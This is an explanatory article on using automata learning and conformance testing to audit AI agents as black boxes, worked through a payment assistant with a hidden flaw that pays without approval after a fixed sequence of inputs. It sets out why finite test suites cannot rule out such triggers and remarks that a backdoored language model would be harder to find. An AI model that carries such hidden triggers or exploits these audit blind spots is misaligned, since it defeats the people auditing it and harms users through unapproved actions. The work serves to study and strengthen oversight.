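# What black-box automata learning and conformance testing can guarantee about AI agents

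## What are automata learning and conformance testing, and how would one audit an agent with them?

Automata learning is a family of methods for building a finite-state model of a system by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. Conformance testing starts with a model and checks whether a system behaves as the model prescribes. Both treat the system as a black box, and both come with theorems about what a limited number of experiments can establish. The first learning algorithms date from the 1970s, according to *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026), and most of the successes since then concern ordinary software such as network protocols. More recently, *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) applied automata learning to AI agents, and *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) proposed small state machines, extracted from the logs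 of language-model agents, as a basis for safety auditing.

In a black-box audit, the auditor can run the agent but cannot see its source code, network weights or internal activations. The auditor sends messages, supplies the results of tool calls, and observes the agent's answers and actions. The system being audited is the *target*. Its *policy* is the trained rule that picks the agent's next action from what the agent has seen so far. Black-box methods do not use information about how a network encodes the policy, so an auditor can try the same procedure on a recurrent network, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, or a language model that calls tools.

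### Mealy machines and a payment assistant

The standard model is the *Mealy machine*. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and finite sets of inputs and outputs. For each state and input, it specifies one output and one next state. Muškardin (2024) illustrates this with a two-state coffee machine in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*. In the start state, pressing the button gives no coffee. Inserting a coin produces a beep and moves the machine to the other state, where pressing the button gives coffee.

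A state here is the part of the past that still affects future outputs. Two input histories lead to the same state if any further sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs after either one. Fortz and colleagues regard this equivalence as the essential property behind L*-style learning. An experimenter cannot see a state, but can compare the outputs that follow two different histories.

Consider an assistant that handles payments. It takes three inputs: *request* (a user wants a payment made), *approve* and *cancel*. It can ask for approval ("ask"), make the payment ("pay") or do nothing. The correct version needs two states. Each cell in the table below gives the output, then the next state.

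| State | request | approve | cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | ask → waiting | nothing → idle | nothing → idle |
| waiting | ask → waiting | pay → idle | nothing → idle |

Now suppose that training has left a flaw. After three cancelled requests with no approve in between, the assistant pays on the next request without approval. It needs more states to keep count of the cancelled requests. The number in each state's name below is the number of cancelled requests since the last approve or unapproved payment.

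| State | request | approve | cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle-0 | ask → waiting-0 | nothing → idle-0 | nothing → idle-0 |
| waiting-0 | ask → waiting-0 | pay → idle-0 | nothing → idle-1 |
| idle-1 | ask → waiting-1 | nothing → idle-0 | nothing → idle-1 |
| waiting-1 | ask → waiting-1 | pay → idle-0 | nothing → idle-2 |
| idle-2 | ask → waiting-2 | nothing → idle-0 | nothing → idle-2 |
| waiting-2 | ask → waiting-2 | pay → idle-0 | nothing → idle-3 |
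| idle-3 | **pay** → idle-0 | nothing → idle-0 | nothing → idle-3 |

The correct version has two states and the faulty one has seven. They respond identically to all 1,092 sequences of one to six inputs. Of the 2,187 sequences of seven inputs, only one distinguishes them: request, cancel, request, cancel, request, cancel, request. The faulty version answers the last request with "pay" instead of "ask".

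### Building a model

A learning algorithm, or learner, starts with only the list of inputs. It uses two kinds of query, which Dana Angluin set out in 1987 together with the L* algorithm. An *output query* runs one input sequence on the target from its start state and records the outputs. For targets that output only yes or no, the older name is membership query. Muškardin explains that, in practice, the auditor has to implement a reset, which returns the target to its start state, and a step, which applies a single input.

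The payment assistant outputs nothing when approve is the first input, but makes a payment when approve follows a request. Since the same input produced two different outputs, the assistant must have at least two states, and the learner can use approve to tell them apart. To find out which state an input leads to, the learner sends that input, then approve, and checks for a payment. The sequence request, request, approve ends in a payment, so a repeated request leaves the assistant waiting. The sequence request, cancel, approve ends without one, so cancel returns the assistant to idle. Six output queries of this kind, none longer than three inputs, fill every cell of the two-state table.

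That table is the learner's *hypothesis*, its current model of the target. The faulty assistant gives the same answers to all six queries, so the learner builds the same two-state table for it. The probe does not distinguish an assistant that has had no cancelled requests from one that has had two, and sending approve also resets the count to zero.

The *equivalence query* catches such mistakes by comparing the hypothesis with the target on every possible input sequence. The answer is either yes, which ends learning, or a *counterexample*, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and target give different outputs. The seven-input sequence above would prove that two states are too few, and the learner would return to output queries to find the missing ones. *LearnLib*, a 2025 paper by Frohme, Howar and Steffen on the software library of that name, describes the whole process as alternating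 between exploration and verification until no further counterexample is found.

Some algorithms, such as the one in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a model from existing logs without running queries. Fortz and colleagues point out that these passive methods usually give fewer guarantees about the result. If no customer in the logs cancelled three times in a row, the algorithm cannot try that case.

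### Checking against a model

In Angluin's scheme, a teacher with full knowledge of the target answers the equivalence query. An auditor facing a black box has no such teacher and uses conformance testing instead. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hypothesis serves as the specification and the target as the implementation. The tester derives a set of input sequences, called a *test suite*, from the hypothesis, runs each one on the target as an output query, and compares the target's outputs with those of the hypothesis. Any mismatch is a counterexample. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that running these tests accounts for most interactions with the target.

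*Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), a review of 52 papers on testing with learned models, traces the connection between learning and testing to the early 1980s. Timothy Budd and Angluin proposed then that a set of tests is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the program.

If the auditor can write down the correct behaviour, as in the two-state table, that table is the specification, and the auditor can test the agent against it without learning a model. Most trained agents have no such table, so the auditor learns a model of the agent and searches it for bad behaviour, such as a payment on a request that nobody approved. The model is finite, so a computer can search it exhaustively. If the search finds an unapproved payment, the auditor replays the sequence on the agent. If the agent pays, the flaw is real. If it does not, the sequence is a counterexample that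 the auditor uses to improve the model. Doron Peled and colleagues introduced this combination of learning, searching and testing in 1999 as black-box checking.

If the search finds nothing, the auditor knows that the *model* never pays without approval. This holds for the agent only to the extent that the agent behaves like the model.

### The mapper

Users of a real assistant can phrase a payment request in many ways, and the assistant can reply with any text. A *mapper* translates between these messages and the small set of symbols that the learner uses. When the learner sends "request", the mapper might type "Please pay invoice 4417, 300 euros". The mapper then returns "ask" to the learner if the assistant asks whether to go ahead, or "pay" if it calls the bank's payment tool.

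Learning network protocols raises the same problem. A connection request in MQTT, a messaging protocol, can carry an unbounded payload, a custom user name and many combinations of settings. Muškardin reports that the usual remedy is to fix a single configuration or treat a group of configurations as one input. Every result then applies to the target and the mapper together. For example, a mapper that always requests a payment of 300 euros will never reveal that the assistant asks for approval before paying 300 euros but pays 3 euros without asking. Writing a mapper by hand is also slow, and Fortz and colleagues list it among the factors that limit where the method applies.

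### What the theorems assume

Conformance testing without assumptions is impossible. As Gargantini, in *Conformance Testing*, a textbook chapter from 2005, puts it, for every test one can build a faulty machine that passes. The chapter therefore numbers its assumptions one by one, and the learning literature has a similar set. For an audit, the classical list comes to this:

- Finite sets of inputs and outputs. The model and the target share them, and the target responds to every input in every state.
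- Repeatable answers. The same input sequence, run from the start state, always gives the same outputs.
- A reliable reset. The auditor can return the target to the same start state before each query.
- Finitely many states. Some Mealy machine, of whatever size, describes the target exactly.
- A target that does not change, either during testing or afterwards.

Gargantini requires only that the target stay the same *during* testing, which is enough for the proofs. The auditor also has to assume that the agent stays the same afterwards, because the audit is meant to describe the agent in use.

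Some of these requirements are less strict than others. Gargantini classes the reset as convenient but not essential, and Fortz and colleagues list several algorithms that work without one, though each makes its own assumptions. When noise makes answers vary, the common workaround is to repeat a query and use the majority answer, which requires many more queries. Whether a trained policy meets these requirements is a separate question from what follows if it does.

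### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest result an audit could seek is exact equivalence, which means that the model and the agent give the same outputs on every input sequence of any length. Any property of the model's behaviour, such as never paying without approval, would then also hold for the agent. Testing alone cannot establish equivalence, because a system can match the model for as many inputs as the longest test contains, depart from it afterwards, and still pass every test (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) therefore claims only that a model obtained with the help of testing agrees with the system on the input sequences that the learner and the tester actually ran.

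The next best guarantee is equivalence within an assumed *fault domain*, the set of possible targets that the tester assumes includes the real one. A test suite is *complete* for that domain if every wrong target in it fails at least one test. If the real target is in the domain, passing a finite complete suite proves that it agrees with the model on infinitely many sequences. Testers usually assume a limit on the number of states. As Kocsis and colleagues set out, a target that passes a suite built with the W-method, a classical recipe for complete suites, must be equivalent to the model if it has no more states than the model, and a larger suite extends this result to targets with up to *k* extra states. The faulty payment assistant has five more states than the two-state model, so the result does not cover it if the tester allowed for only two extra states.

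An auditor may also settle for a bounded error rate. The tester runs input sequences drawn at random from a stated distribution. If enough of them reveal no difference between the model and the agent, the tester can conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model is wrong on at most a share ε of the sequences from that distribution. This is called a *PAC guarantee*, for "probably approximately correct". It needs no limit on the number of states, but it allows rare faults. If the distribution gives equal weight to every sequence of seven inputs, the two-state model is wrong about the faulty assistant on one sequence in 2,187, about 0.05 per cent. A certificate with ε set at 0.1 per cent would be correct, and the assistant would still make payments that nobody approved. Customers who often request and cancel would also encounter the fault far more often than the certified rate, because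 their inputs do not follow that distribution.

### Where the methods have worked

Communication protocols are the best-documented application. Fortz and colleagues list studies of protocols including TCP, TLS, SSH, Bluetooth Low Energy, QUIC and MQTT. In a typical study, such as those of TCP, experimenters send packets in the format the standard specifies, record the responses, and compare the machine learned from them with the one in the standard. In one TCP study, the implementation in every operating system examined deviated from the standard. Researchers have also learned models of bank cards, biometric passports and processors' caching policies.

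Embedded controllers are another established use. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) learned a model of a component that manages engine status in Océ printers and copiers. Their software constructed hypotheses very effectively, and the main difficulty was finding counterexamples to them. Other groups have learned models of industrial control software and of a self-driving car's lane-change module. Frohme and colleagues cite 20 publications that used LearnLib as a ready-made tool and 13 more that built their own tools on it.

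How long learning takes depends mostly on the target system. Muškardin needed about 260 seconds to learn a three-state model of an MQTT system, because the system was slow to answer each query, but about one second to learn a simulated machine with 2,000 states. Kruger and colleagues write that a complete model of a large real-world system often cannot be learned within a day.

According to the 2026 research agenda by Fortz and colleagues, active learning produces concise and often precise models, with guarantees that the model is minimal and that the learning process converges. It can therefore supply the models that formal verification, test generation and runtime monitoring require and that industry rarely produces. The agenda also lists 35 open challenges. One is how to obtain such models for machine-learning systems, where Fortz and colleagues see considerable potential and point to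 successes with recurrent neural networks. Another is how to measure how accurately a learned model represents its target, which the agenda describes as still largely an open problem.

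## What does exact learning prove, and which part can no tester supply?

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) proves that the L* algorithm learns a perfectly accurate model, but the proof requires a teacher who answers every equivalence query truthfully. The payment assistant is small enough that we can work through L* by hand and see how much of the result depends on that teacher.

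### The observation table

L* keeps its results in an *observation table*. Each row is a history, an input sequence run from the start state. Each column is a probe, an input sequence run after the history. Each cell records the target's outputs in response to the probe. In the version for Mealy machines that Muškardin describes, the table begins with each individual input as a probe.

The learner starts with the empty history as its only state. It fills in the row for that history and the rows for the one-input histories *request*, *approve* and *cancel*. After *approve* or *cancel*, the correct assistant responds to every probe as it did at the start. After *request*, it responds to *approve* with a payment, so the *request* row matches no state the learner has so far.

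A table is *closed* if every one-input extension of a state's history has the same row as some state. This table is not closed, so the learner turns the history *request* into a second state and adds its three one-input extensions to the table.

| History | request | approve | cancel | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ask | nothing | nothing | state "idle" |
| request | ask | pay | nothing | state "waiting" |
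| approve | ask | nothing | nothing | same as idle |
| cancel | ask | nothing | nothing | same as idle |
| request, request | ask | pay | nothing | same as waiting |
| request, approve | ask | nothing | nothing | same as idle |
| request, cancel | ask | nothing | nothing | same as idle |

The table is now closed, so the learner can read a hypothesis from it. Each state's row gives its outputs, and the matching rows show the transitions (the next state for each input). For example, *request, cancel* has the same row as the empty history, so cancel leads from waiting back to idle. The result is the correct two-state machine. Filling the 21 cells takes 15 runs, because a longer run also reveals the outputs along the way. The learner in the previous section needed only six because it used approve as its only probe.

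The learner then asks the equivalence query, the teacher answers yes, and learning ends.

### What a counterexample adds

Suppose the target is instead the faulty assistant. Its outputs match the previous target's in all 21 cells, so the learner proposes the same two states. This time the teacher returns the seven-input counterexample from the previous section (request, cancel, request, cancel, request, cancel, request), which ends in an unapproved payment.

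The learner must find which transition is wrong. In the hypothesis, *request* followed by *cancel* leads back to the start state. If that were true, dropping these two inputs from the front of the counterexample would leave the last output unchanged. The learner runs the remaining five inputs from the start, and the assistant asks for approval instead of paying. The history *request, cancel* and the empty history therefore lead to different states, and these five inputs distinguish them. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire devised this way of processing counterexamples, which locates the faulty transition by binary search and takes three extra queries here.

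The five inputs become a fourth column. The row for *request, cancel* now matches no existing state, so the table is no longer closed and the learner adds a state. The extensions of that state produce more unmatched rows, until the learner has seven states. Two of the columns are enough to distinguish all seven:

| State in the faulty assistant | Output to approve | Request in the five-input probe that triggers a payment |
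|---|---|---|
| idle-0 | nothing | none |
| waiting-0 | pay | none |
| idle-1 | nothing | third |
| waiting-1 | pay | third |
| idle-2 | nothing | second |
| waiting-2 | pay | second |
| idle-3 | nothing | first |

One counterexample turned the two-state model into an exact model of the faulty assistant, including the payment without approval. The finished table has 22 rows and four columns, or 88 cells. Without a teacher to supply the counterexample, a tester who tried the 2,187 seven-input sequences in random order would need 1,094 runs on average to find it.

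### Why the algorithm ends with the right machine

Every counterexample adds at least one state, for the same reason as in the example. Suppose we cut the counterexample off at the first output that the hypothesis gets wrong, then replace longer and longer parts of its front with the short history that leads to the same state in the hypothesis. The target's last output contradicts the hypothesis when nothing is replaced, but agrees with it when everything except the last input is replaced, because that output is already in the table. The output must therefore change at some step in between. At that step, the remaining inputs distinguish two histories that the hypothesis treated as one, and adding those inputs as a column creates a row that matches no existing state.

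The number of states is also limited. Two histories with different rows must lead to different states of the target, since the same probe produced different outputs after each. If the smallest machine that describes the target has *n* states, the learner can find at most *n* different rows. It starts with one state, so it can receive at most *n* − 1 counterexamples before the teacher has to answer yes.

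If the teacher answers equivalence queries truthfully, L* provably stops, and its final hypothesis is the smallest machine equivalent to the target. The learner's own experiments ensure that it stops and adds no unnecessary states, but only the teacher's final "yes" establishes that the hypothesis is correct.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the running time as polynomial in *n*, the number of states in the target, and *m*, the length of the longest counterexample. With Rivest and Schapire's method and *p* inputs, the table has at most 1 + *pn* rows and *p* + *n* − 1 columns. For a target with 100 states and ten inputs, that is at most 1,001 rows and 109 columns, or about 109,000 cells. Processing each counterexample takes roughly log₂ *m* more queries, so a counterexample 1,000 inputs long adds about ten.

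*Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, by Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, reports that the most efficient algorithms need on the order of *pn*² + *n* log *m* output queries, and proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth. For 100 states and ten inputs, the proof uses machines in which the learner must find the destinations of 450 transitions, each with 50 possibilities. Settling one transition can take 49 output queries or one equivalence query. A learner that receives at most 99 counterexamples therefore needs at least 17,199 output queries in the worst case. Later algorithms such as KV, TTT and L# reduce the number of queries, but they still rely on the equivalence query for correctness.

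### Why no finite set of tests can replace the teacher

For any finite set of tests for the two-state payment model, there is a machine that passes every test but also makes payments that nobody approved. If the longest test has 50 inputs, for example, the machine can follow the two-state table for the first 50 inputs while counting them, then pay in response to every later input. It needs at most 101 states: one before the first input, and then one idle and one waiting state for each count from 1 to 50.

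A test with 51 inputs would expose it, but would not expose a similar machine that counts to 51. For any test length, some similar machine would go undetected. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because the faulty machine gives the same outputs as the correct one for the first 50 inputs, so the tester would make the same choices for both.

Equivalence with a black box is undecidable. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) traces this result to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore. According to Muškardin, the problem becomes decidable if the tester knows the maximum number of states the target can have.

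The impossibility applies only to confirming that the model and the target are equivalent. A tester who tries all input sequences in order of length will eventually find a counterexample if the two differ, but will search forever if they don't. An L* learner paired with such a tester would reach a correct model of any finite-state target after finitely many steps, but the auditor could not tell from any observation that it had done so.

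### Combination locks

The counting machine gets larger as the tests get longer, but small machines can also be hard to check. Vaandrager and Melse recount Moore's other example, the *combination lock*, a machine that behaves normally until it receives one exact input sequence.

Suppose a lock takes the digits 0 to 9 as inputs and has an eight-digit code. It outputs "locked" after every digit until someone completes the code, then outputs "open". A wrong digit sends it back to the beginning. The lock needs only eight states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to seven. Yet there are 10⁸ (100 million) eight-digit sequences, and only one opens the lock from its start state.

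The tester has nothing to guide the search, because a sequence with seven correct digits produces the same outputs as one with none. At one run per second, trying every code would take a little over three years. Testing a million different codes would cover one per cent of the possibilities. Each additional digit makes the search ten times longer.

L* does no better on its own. Every output in its first table is "locked", so it proposes a machine with a single state. If a teacher then supplies the code, the learner can reuse it as a counterexample until the hypothesis predicts that the code opens the lock, which takes at most seven rounds. The final table has at most 81 rows and 17 columns, or 1,377 cells. Without the teacher, the learner may have to try up to 100 million sequences to find the code.

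The faulty payment assistant is an easy example of such a lock, with three inputs and a seven-step code. A language model trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase would be a much harder one.

### How many queries does a missing counterexample cost?

Even a learner that knows the number of states can need exponentially many queries. Angluin's 1988 paper proves this with machines that accept one secret binary string and reject all others. For a string of length 30, such a machine has 32 states. The learner may ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete machine and hear whether it is right, but it receives no counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

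In the proof, the teacher delays choosing the string and answers no to every query as long as at least two candidates remain. Each answer rules out at most one string, and all the answers are consistent with any string that is left. The learner may therefore need 2³⁰ − 1 queries, more than a billion. If the teacher had to supply counterexamples, the learner would need only one query. It would propose a machine that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample would be the secret string.

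L* is efficient because it uses both membership and equivalence queries. As Kruger and colleagues report, Angluin showed that a learner using only one kind cannot learn all finite automata with a polynomial number of queries.

Kruger and colleagues observe that in practical applications one or two inputs are often enough to distinguish any two states. For such machines they propose a version of L# with a limited lookahead of *h* inputs, which needs no equivalence queries if every pair of different states gives different outputs within *h* inputs.

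That proviso is an assumption about the target that an auditor cannot check from the outside. In the faulty payment assistant, distinguishing idle-0 from idle-1 takes five inputs, so a lookahead of one or two would miss the fault. In the eight-digit lock, distinguishing the start state from the state after one correct digit takes the remaining seven digits of the code, which are one of ten million possible sequences of that length.

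### What survives an imperfect oracle

Angluin doubted in 1988 that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested random samples as a practical substitute. Several weaker results still hold whichever tests replace the teacher, if the target gives repeatable answers and has a reliable reset.

The learner can make its hypothesis match everything the auditor has recorded by checking each revision against the full log until no disagreements remain. It should recheck old tests because a revised hypothesis may contradict one that an earlier hypothesis passed. Any disagreement is a counterexample found without a new query.

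The model also has no needless states. For every pair of its states, the log contains an experiment that gave different outputs from the two states, so no machine with fewer states could reproduce the same records. An auditor who has found seven states in the payment assistant has therefore proved that it has at least seven, but does not know whether it has more.

A counterexample proves that the previous hypothesis was wrong, no matter how poor the search that found it was. It consists of an input sequence and the outputs that the target produced, and anyone with access to the target can rerun the sequence.

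The learner has observed the output of every transition in its hypothesis, but it infers where each transition leads from a limited number of probes, and it can be wrong. L# makes this inference explicitly by merging a newly reached state with the one known state that no experiment has yet distinguished from it. Kruger and colleagues explain that a counterexample exposes a wrong merger. The two-state model of the faulty assistant gave the correct output, "nothing", for cancel in the waiting state, but it wrongly sent that transition back to idle. The learner had inferred this from three one-input probes, and the error hid the count of cancelled requests.

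## What does an assumed limit on unseen states buy?

If a tester assumes that the target has at most *k* more states than the model, a finite set of tests can check everything the learner inferred about transitions. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently published the W-method, which produces such a set.

### How the W-method builds a suite

The tester derives two sets of input sequences from the model. A *state cover* contains the empty sequence and, for every state of the model, a sequence that reaches that state from the start. A *characterisation set* contains enough sequences to tell every pair of states apart by their outputs. For the two-state payment model, the empty sequence and *request* form a state cover, since they reach idle and waiting respectively. The characterisation set needs only *approve*, which produces a payment in waiting and nothing in idle.

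Each test is a sequence from the state cover, then any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, then a sequence from the characterisation set. The suite contains every combination. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, describe the purpose of each part. The opening gives access to a known state, the free inputs in the middle step on to states that the model may lack, and the ending checks which state the target has reached. With k = 0, there is at most one free input, and the payment model yields eight tests:

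| From the state cover | Free input | From the characterisation set | Expected last output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none | approve | nothing |
| (empty) | request | approve | pay |
| (empty) | approve | approve | nothing |
| (empty) | cancel | approve | nothing |
| request | none | approve | pay |
| request | request | approve | pay |
| request | approve | approve | nothing |
| request | cancel | approve | nothing |

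The second and fifth rows describe the same run, and some tests are the beginnings of longer ones, so five runs cover all eight tests. The faulty assistant passes them all. In the last row, for example, it has moved to idle-1, where *approve* does nothing, just as in idle.

### Why a pass proves equivalence

The completeness theorem concerns a model with *n* states, no two of them equivalent. If a target with at most *n* + *k* states passes the suite, it gives the same outputs as the model on every input sequence. Kruger and colleagues divide the proof into two steps.

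The first step is to show that the tests reach every state of the target. After the *n* cover sequences, the target's answers to the characterising sequences match those of *n* different model states, so the target must be in *n* different states. At most *k* others remain. The shortest route to any of these from the nearest of the *n* states passes only through remaining states and never visits one twice, so it takes at most *k* inputs. Each state of the target is therefore reached by some cover sequence followed by at most *k* free inputs.

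In the second step, we label each state of the target with the model state that produces the same outputs on the characterising sequences. Each state gets exactly one label, because those sequences separate all the model states. The suite allows one more free input, so it tests every transition out of every target state. Since the target passed, each transition produces the output that the model predicts and leads to a state with the predicted label. If we follow any input sequence through the target and the model side by side, the outputs will therefore never differ.

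The faulty payment assistant has five extra states. With k = 4, the suite has 728 tests, and the assistant passes them all. The longest tests have seven inputs and end in *approve*, but the only seven-input sequence that exposes the fault ends in *request*. With k = 5, the suite grows to 2,186 tests, or 1,215 runs after removing repeats and shorter runs contained in longer ones. Exactly one test exposes the fault, when the assistant pays without approval on the seventh input. That test starts with *request* from the state cover, continues with the six free inputs *cancel, request, cancel, request, cancel, request*, and ends with *approve*.

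With an assumed limit on states, brute force could also provide a proof. If two machines with *n* and *m* states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs. For the payment assistant, that means trying all 6,561 sequences of eight inputs. The W-method needs modestly fewer tests here, but far fewer for larger models. With 20 states in the model, ten inputs and k = 3, brute force would take 10⁴² sequences, while the W-method needs about a million tests if five characterising sequences suffice.

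### What each extra state costs

The number of tests is n × w × (1 + p + p² + … + p^(k+1)), where *p* is the number of inputs and *w* is the number of characterising sequences. The table shows the results for that 20-state model at ten seconds per test.

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests | Time, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 3 hours |
| 1 | 11,100 | 31 hours |
| 2 | 111,100 | 13 days |
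| 3 | 1,111,100 | 129 days |
| 4 | 11,111,100 | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 111,111,100 | 35 years |

Running a thousand copies of the agent in parallel would cut the time in the last row to 13 days, but a sixth extra state would raise it to about 130 days.

The test suite grows exponentially with *k* but, for a fixed *k*, at most with the square of the number of model states *n*, because a model with *n* states never needs more than n − 1 characterising sequences. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) traces the exponential growth to the free inputs in the middle of each test and calls this part unavoidable. A target with *k* extra states can have a combination lock with a code of k + 1 inputs behind any known state. The paper also reports that the W-method is optimal in the worst case and that later methods mostly reduce the inputs needed at the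 end of each test.

The *Wp-method*, for example, still uses the whole characterisation set after up to *k* free inputs. After *k* + 1 free inputs, it uses only the sequences that separate the state the model predicts from all other states. If two of the five sequences are enough for this in the 20-state example, the suite for *k* = 3 shrinks from 1,111,100 tests to 511,100. Allowing for one more extra state still makes the suite about ten times larger.

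### Making the middle part smaller

A tester can reduce the exponential part only by assuming something more about the target. Kruger and colleagues assume that some inputs do not help reach new states, and leave them out of most of the middle part. In their example of a coffee machine with a tea button that never dispenses anything, dropping two of the four inputs reduces a suite from 112 tests to 12. They had industrial systems in mind, such as a lithography machine component where about 100 inputs always lead to the same dead end.

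Their construction leaves the last two free inputs unrestricted. If the auditor of the payment assistant excludes *approve* from the earlier inputs, the suite for k = 5 shrinks from 2,186 tests to 566 and still finds the fault. If the auditor excludes *cancel* instead, the suite also has 566 tests but misses the fault. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester cannot check such assumptions on a black box. They therefore use the small suites to speed up the search for counterexamples, mixing several suites and favouring those that have found counterexamples before.

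Knowledge of the software around the target is a firmer basis. Larrauri and Bloem study a component whose inputs all come from other parts of a system that the tester knows completely, so the tester needs to consider only the sequences those parts can produce. Suppose the assistant sits behind a web form that offers *approve* and *cancel* only after a request, and accepts a new request only after one of them. The form can produce only eight of the 2,187 sequences of seven inputs, and one of those eight exposes the fault. The guarantee holds only while the assistant stays behind that form.

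### Assuming closeness instead of a number

The proof of the W-method uses the limit on the number of states only once, to show that every state of the target lies within *k* inputs of a state that the cover reaches. Vaandrager and Melse assume this directly, and show that several classical test suites, with no added tests, are complete for far more machines than their inventors claimed.

Let *A* be a state cover with exactly one sequence for each state of the model. The new fault domain is the union of two sets of machines:

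- machines in which every state is reachable by a sequence from *A* followed by at most *k* inputs;
- machines in which two different sequences from *A* lead to equivalent states.

The second set contains machines of unlimited size, but a target in this set must fail one of the tests that check the cover, because it gives the same answers after the two sequences where the model predicts different ones. Vaandrager and Melse include these machines because the union then contains every machine with at most n + k states. A suite that is complete for the union is *k-A-complete*, and therefore also complete in the older sense (*k-complete*).

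The maximum number of states in a machine from the first set can grow exponentially with *k*. For the payment model with k = 5, the set includes machines with up to 607 states, while the older domain includes only those with up to seven. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a learned model of the FreeBSD TCP server, which has 55 states and 13 inputs. Allowing two inputs beyond that model's state cover brings in machines with up to 9,309 states.

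Such a machine arises if the real agent behind the 20-state model with ten inputs also remembers whether the user has ever mentioned a manager. Mentioning a manager is one of the ten inputs, and in the model it never changes the state. This yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states to 40. A tester who limits only the number of extra states needs k = 20 and about 10²³ tests. But each new state is only one input away from its counterpart without the mention, so a tester who assumes closeness needs k = 1 and 11,100 tests. If the new variable ever affects an output, one of those tests will fail.

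Researchers have already applied the idea to other kinds of automata. *k-A-Complete Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Pellen, 2025) proves the same kind of completeness for machines that can also react to timeouts. Kocsis and colleagues use a similarly broad fault domain when they extend the W-method to nondeterministic and weighted automata.

### Which suites have the stronger guarantee?

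Vaandrager and Melse give a condition that a tester can check before running a suite. The tester arranges the tests as a tree in which each node is an input history. Two nodes are *apart* if the suite continues both with the same inputs and the model predicts different outputs. A suite is k-A-complete if its tree meets four requirements:

1. The sequences in *A* lead to *n* nodes, one for each model state, and every two of these nodes are apart. The path to each of them passes only through others of the *n*.
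2. Each of these *n* nodes has a branch for every input, and so does every node up to *k* inputs beyond them.
3. Each node exactly k + 1 inputs beyond them is apart from all but one of the *n* nodes, which identifies the state it should correspond to.
4. Take any node k + 1 inputs beyond the *n* nodes and any node between one and *k* inputs beyond them. Either the suite leaves the same candidate states open for both, or the two nodes are apart from each other.

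Without the last requirement, a faulty target could pass the suite. Two histories may lead to the same state of the target although the model predicts different states. If the suite tests the two histories with different endings, the target can give the expected answer each time. *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an example of such a machine. The tree of tests identifies every node correctly, but the machine still differs from the model on a sequence of six inputs.

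The W-method meets the requirements because it uses the same endings everywhere. The Wp-method does too, because it uses the full set of endings for all but the last free input. The *HSI-method* uses a separate set of endings for each model state, but it also meets the requirements because any two of these sets share a sequence that tells their states apart. Smeenk and colleagues used a variant of HSI on the Océ printer component, so their method also has the stronger guarantee.

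Three methods that aim for smaller suites, H, SPY and SPYH, do not always have it. They are complete for targets with at most *k* extra states, but the proof for H, for example, relies on counting those states and does not work from closeness alone. Vaandrager and Melse demonstrate the gap for SPYH with a turnstile that has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, *coin* and *push*. Its SPYH suite for one extra state has five tests:

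- coin, coin, coin, push
- coin, coin, push, push
- coin, push, push, push
- push, coin, push, coin, push
- push, push, push

A faulty turnstile with three extra states, each one input away from a known state, passes all five tests. It gives a wrong output on *coin, push, coin, push*. The fourth test contains that sequence, but only after an initial push, which takes the faulty machine to a different state. The W-method would need six runs for this turnstile, one more than the five used here, and would find the fault because one of its runs is *coin, push, coin, push*.

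An auditor can check the requirements by computer in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes in the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with *k*. The requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so a suite that fails them may still be complete.

### Can anyone justify a value of *k*?

Tests can only establish a minimum number of states, so an upper limit has to come from somewhere else. Chow thought people could reasonably set one if they had analysed the specification carefully and built the design themselves. Vaandrager and colleagues point out that this relies on knowledge of the system's internals. They see no sensible way to establish a small limit for a black box, because each additional yes-or-no variable in the software can double the number of states. Ten of them could turn a 20-state agent into one with 20,480 states.

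They justify closeness by how software usually goes wrong. A state cover typically consists of the shortest routes to the model's states. These routes correspond to common scenarios, such as a connection that proceeds normally. A bug may add many states, but they expect a few unusual inputs after a common scenario to reach those states.

To test this expectation, Vaandrager and colleagues measured 261 models that researchers had learned from implementations of four security protocols: DTLS, TLS, SSH and EDHOC. For each protocol, they collected common scenarios, consisting of the steps of normal sessions and a sequence that typically leads to a dead end, such as a disconnection. They then counted how many further inputs it took to reach the most remote state of each model. It took three or fewer in 252 models and never more than six. The model of one SSH server had 66 states, and the 41 that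 the common scenarios didn't reach were all within three inputs of states that they did. The researchers therefore consider k = 3 a reasonable hypothesis for a tester of these protocols.

The nine models with more remote states all came from faulty implementations. In the most extreme case, a DTLS client started by accepting a message that should have made it disconnect, and then completed an alternative handshake. That produced a chain of states up to six inputs away from the normal ones. The bug was still visible after two inputs, because the client responded to the next message when it should already have disconnected. Test suites for k = 3 can detect the bugs behind all nine models.

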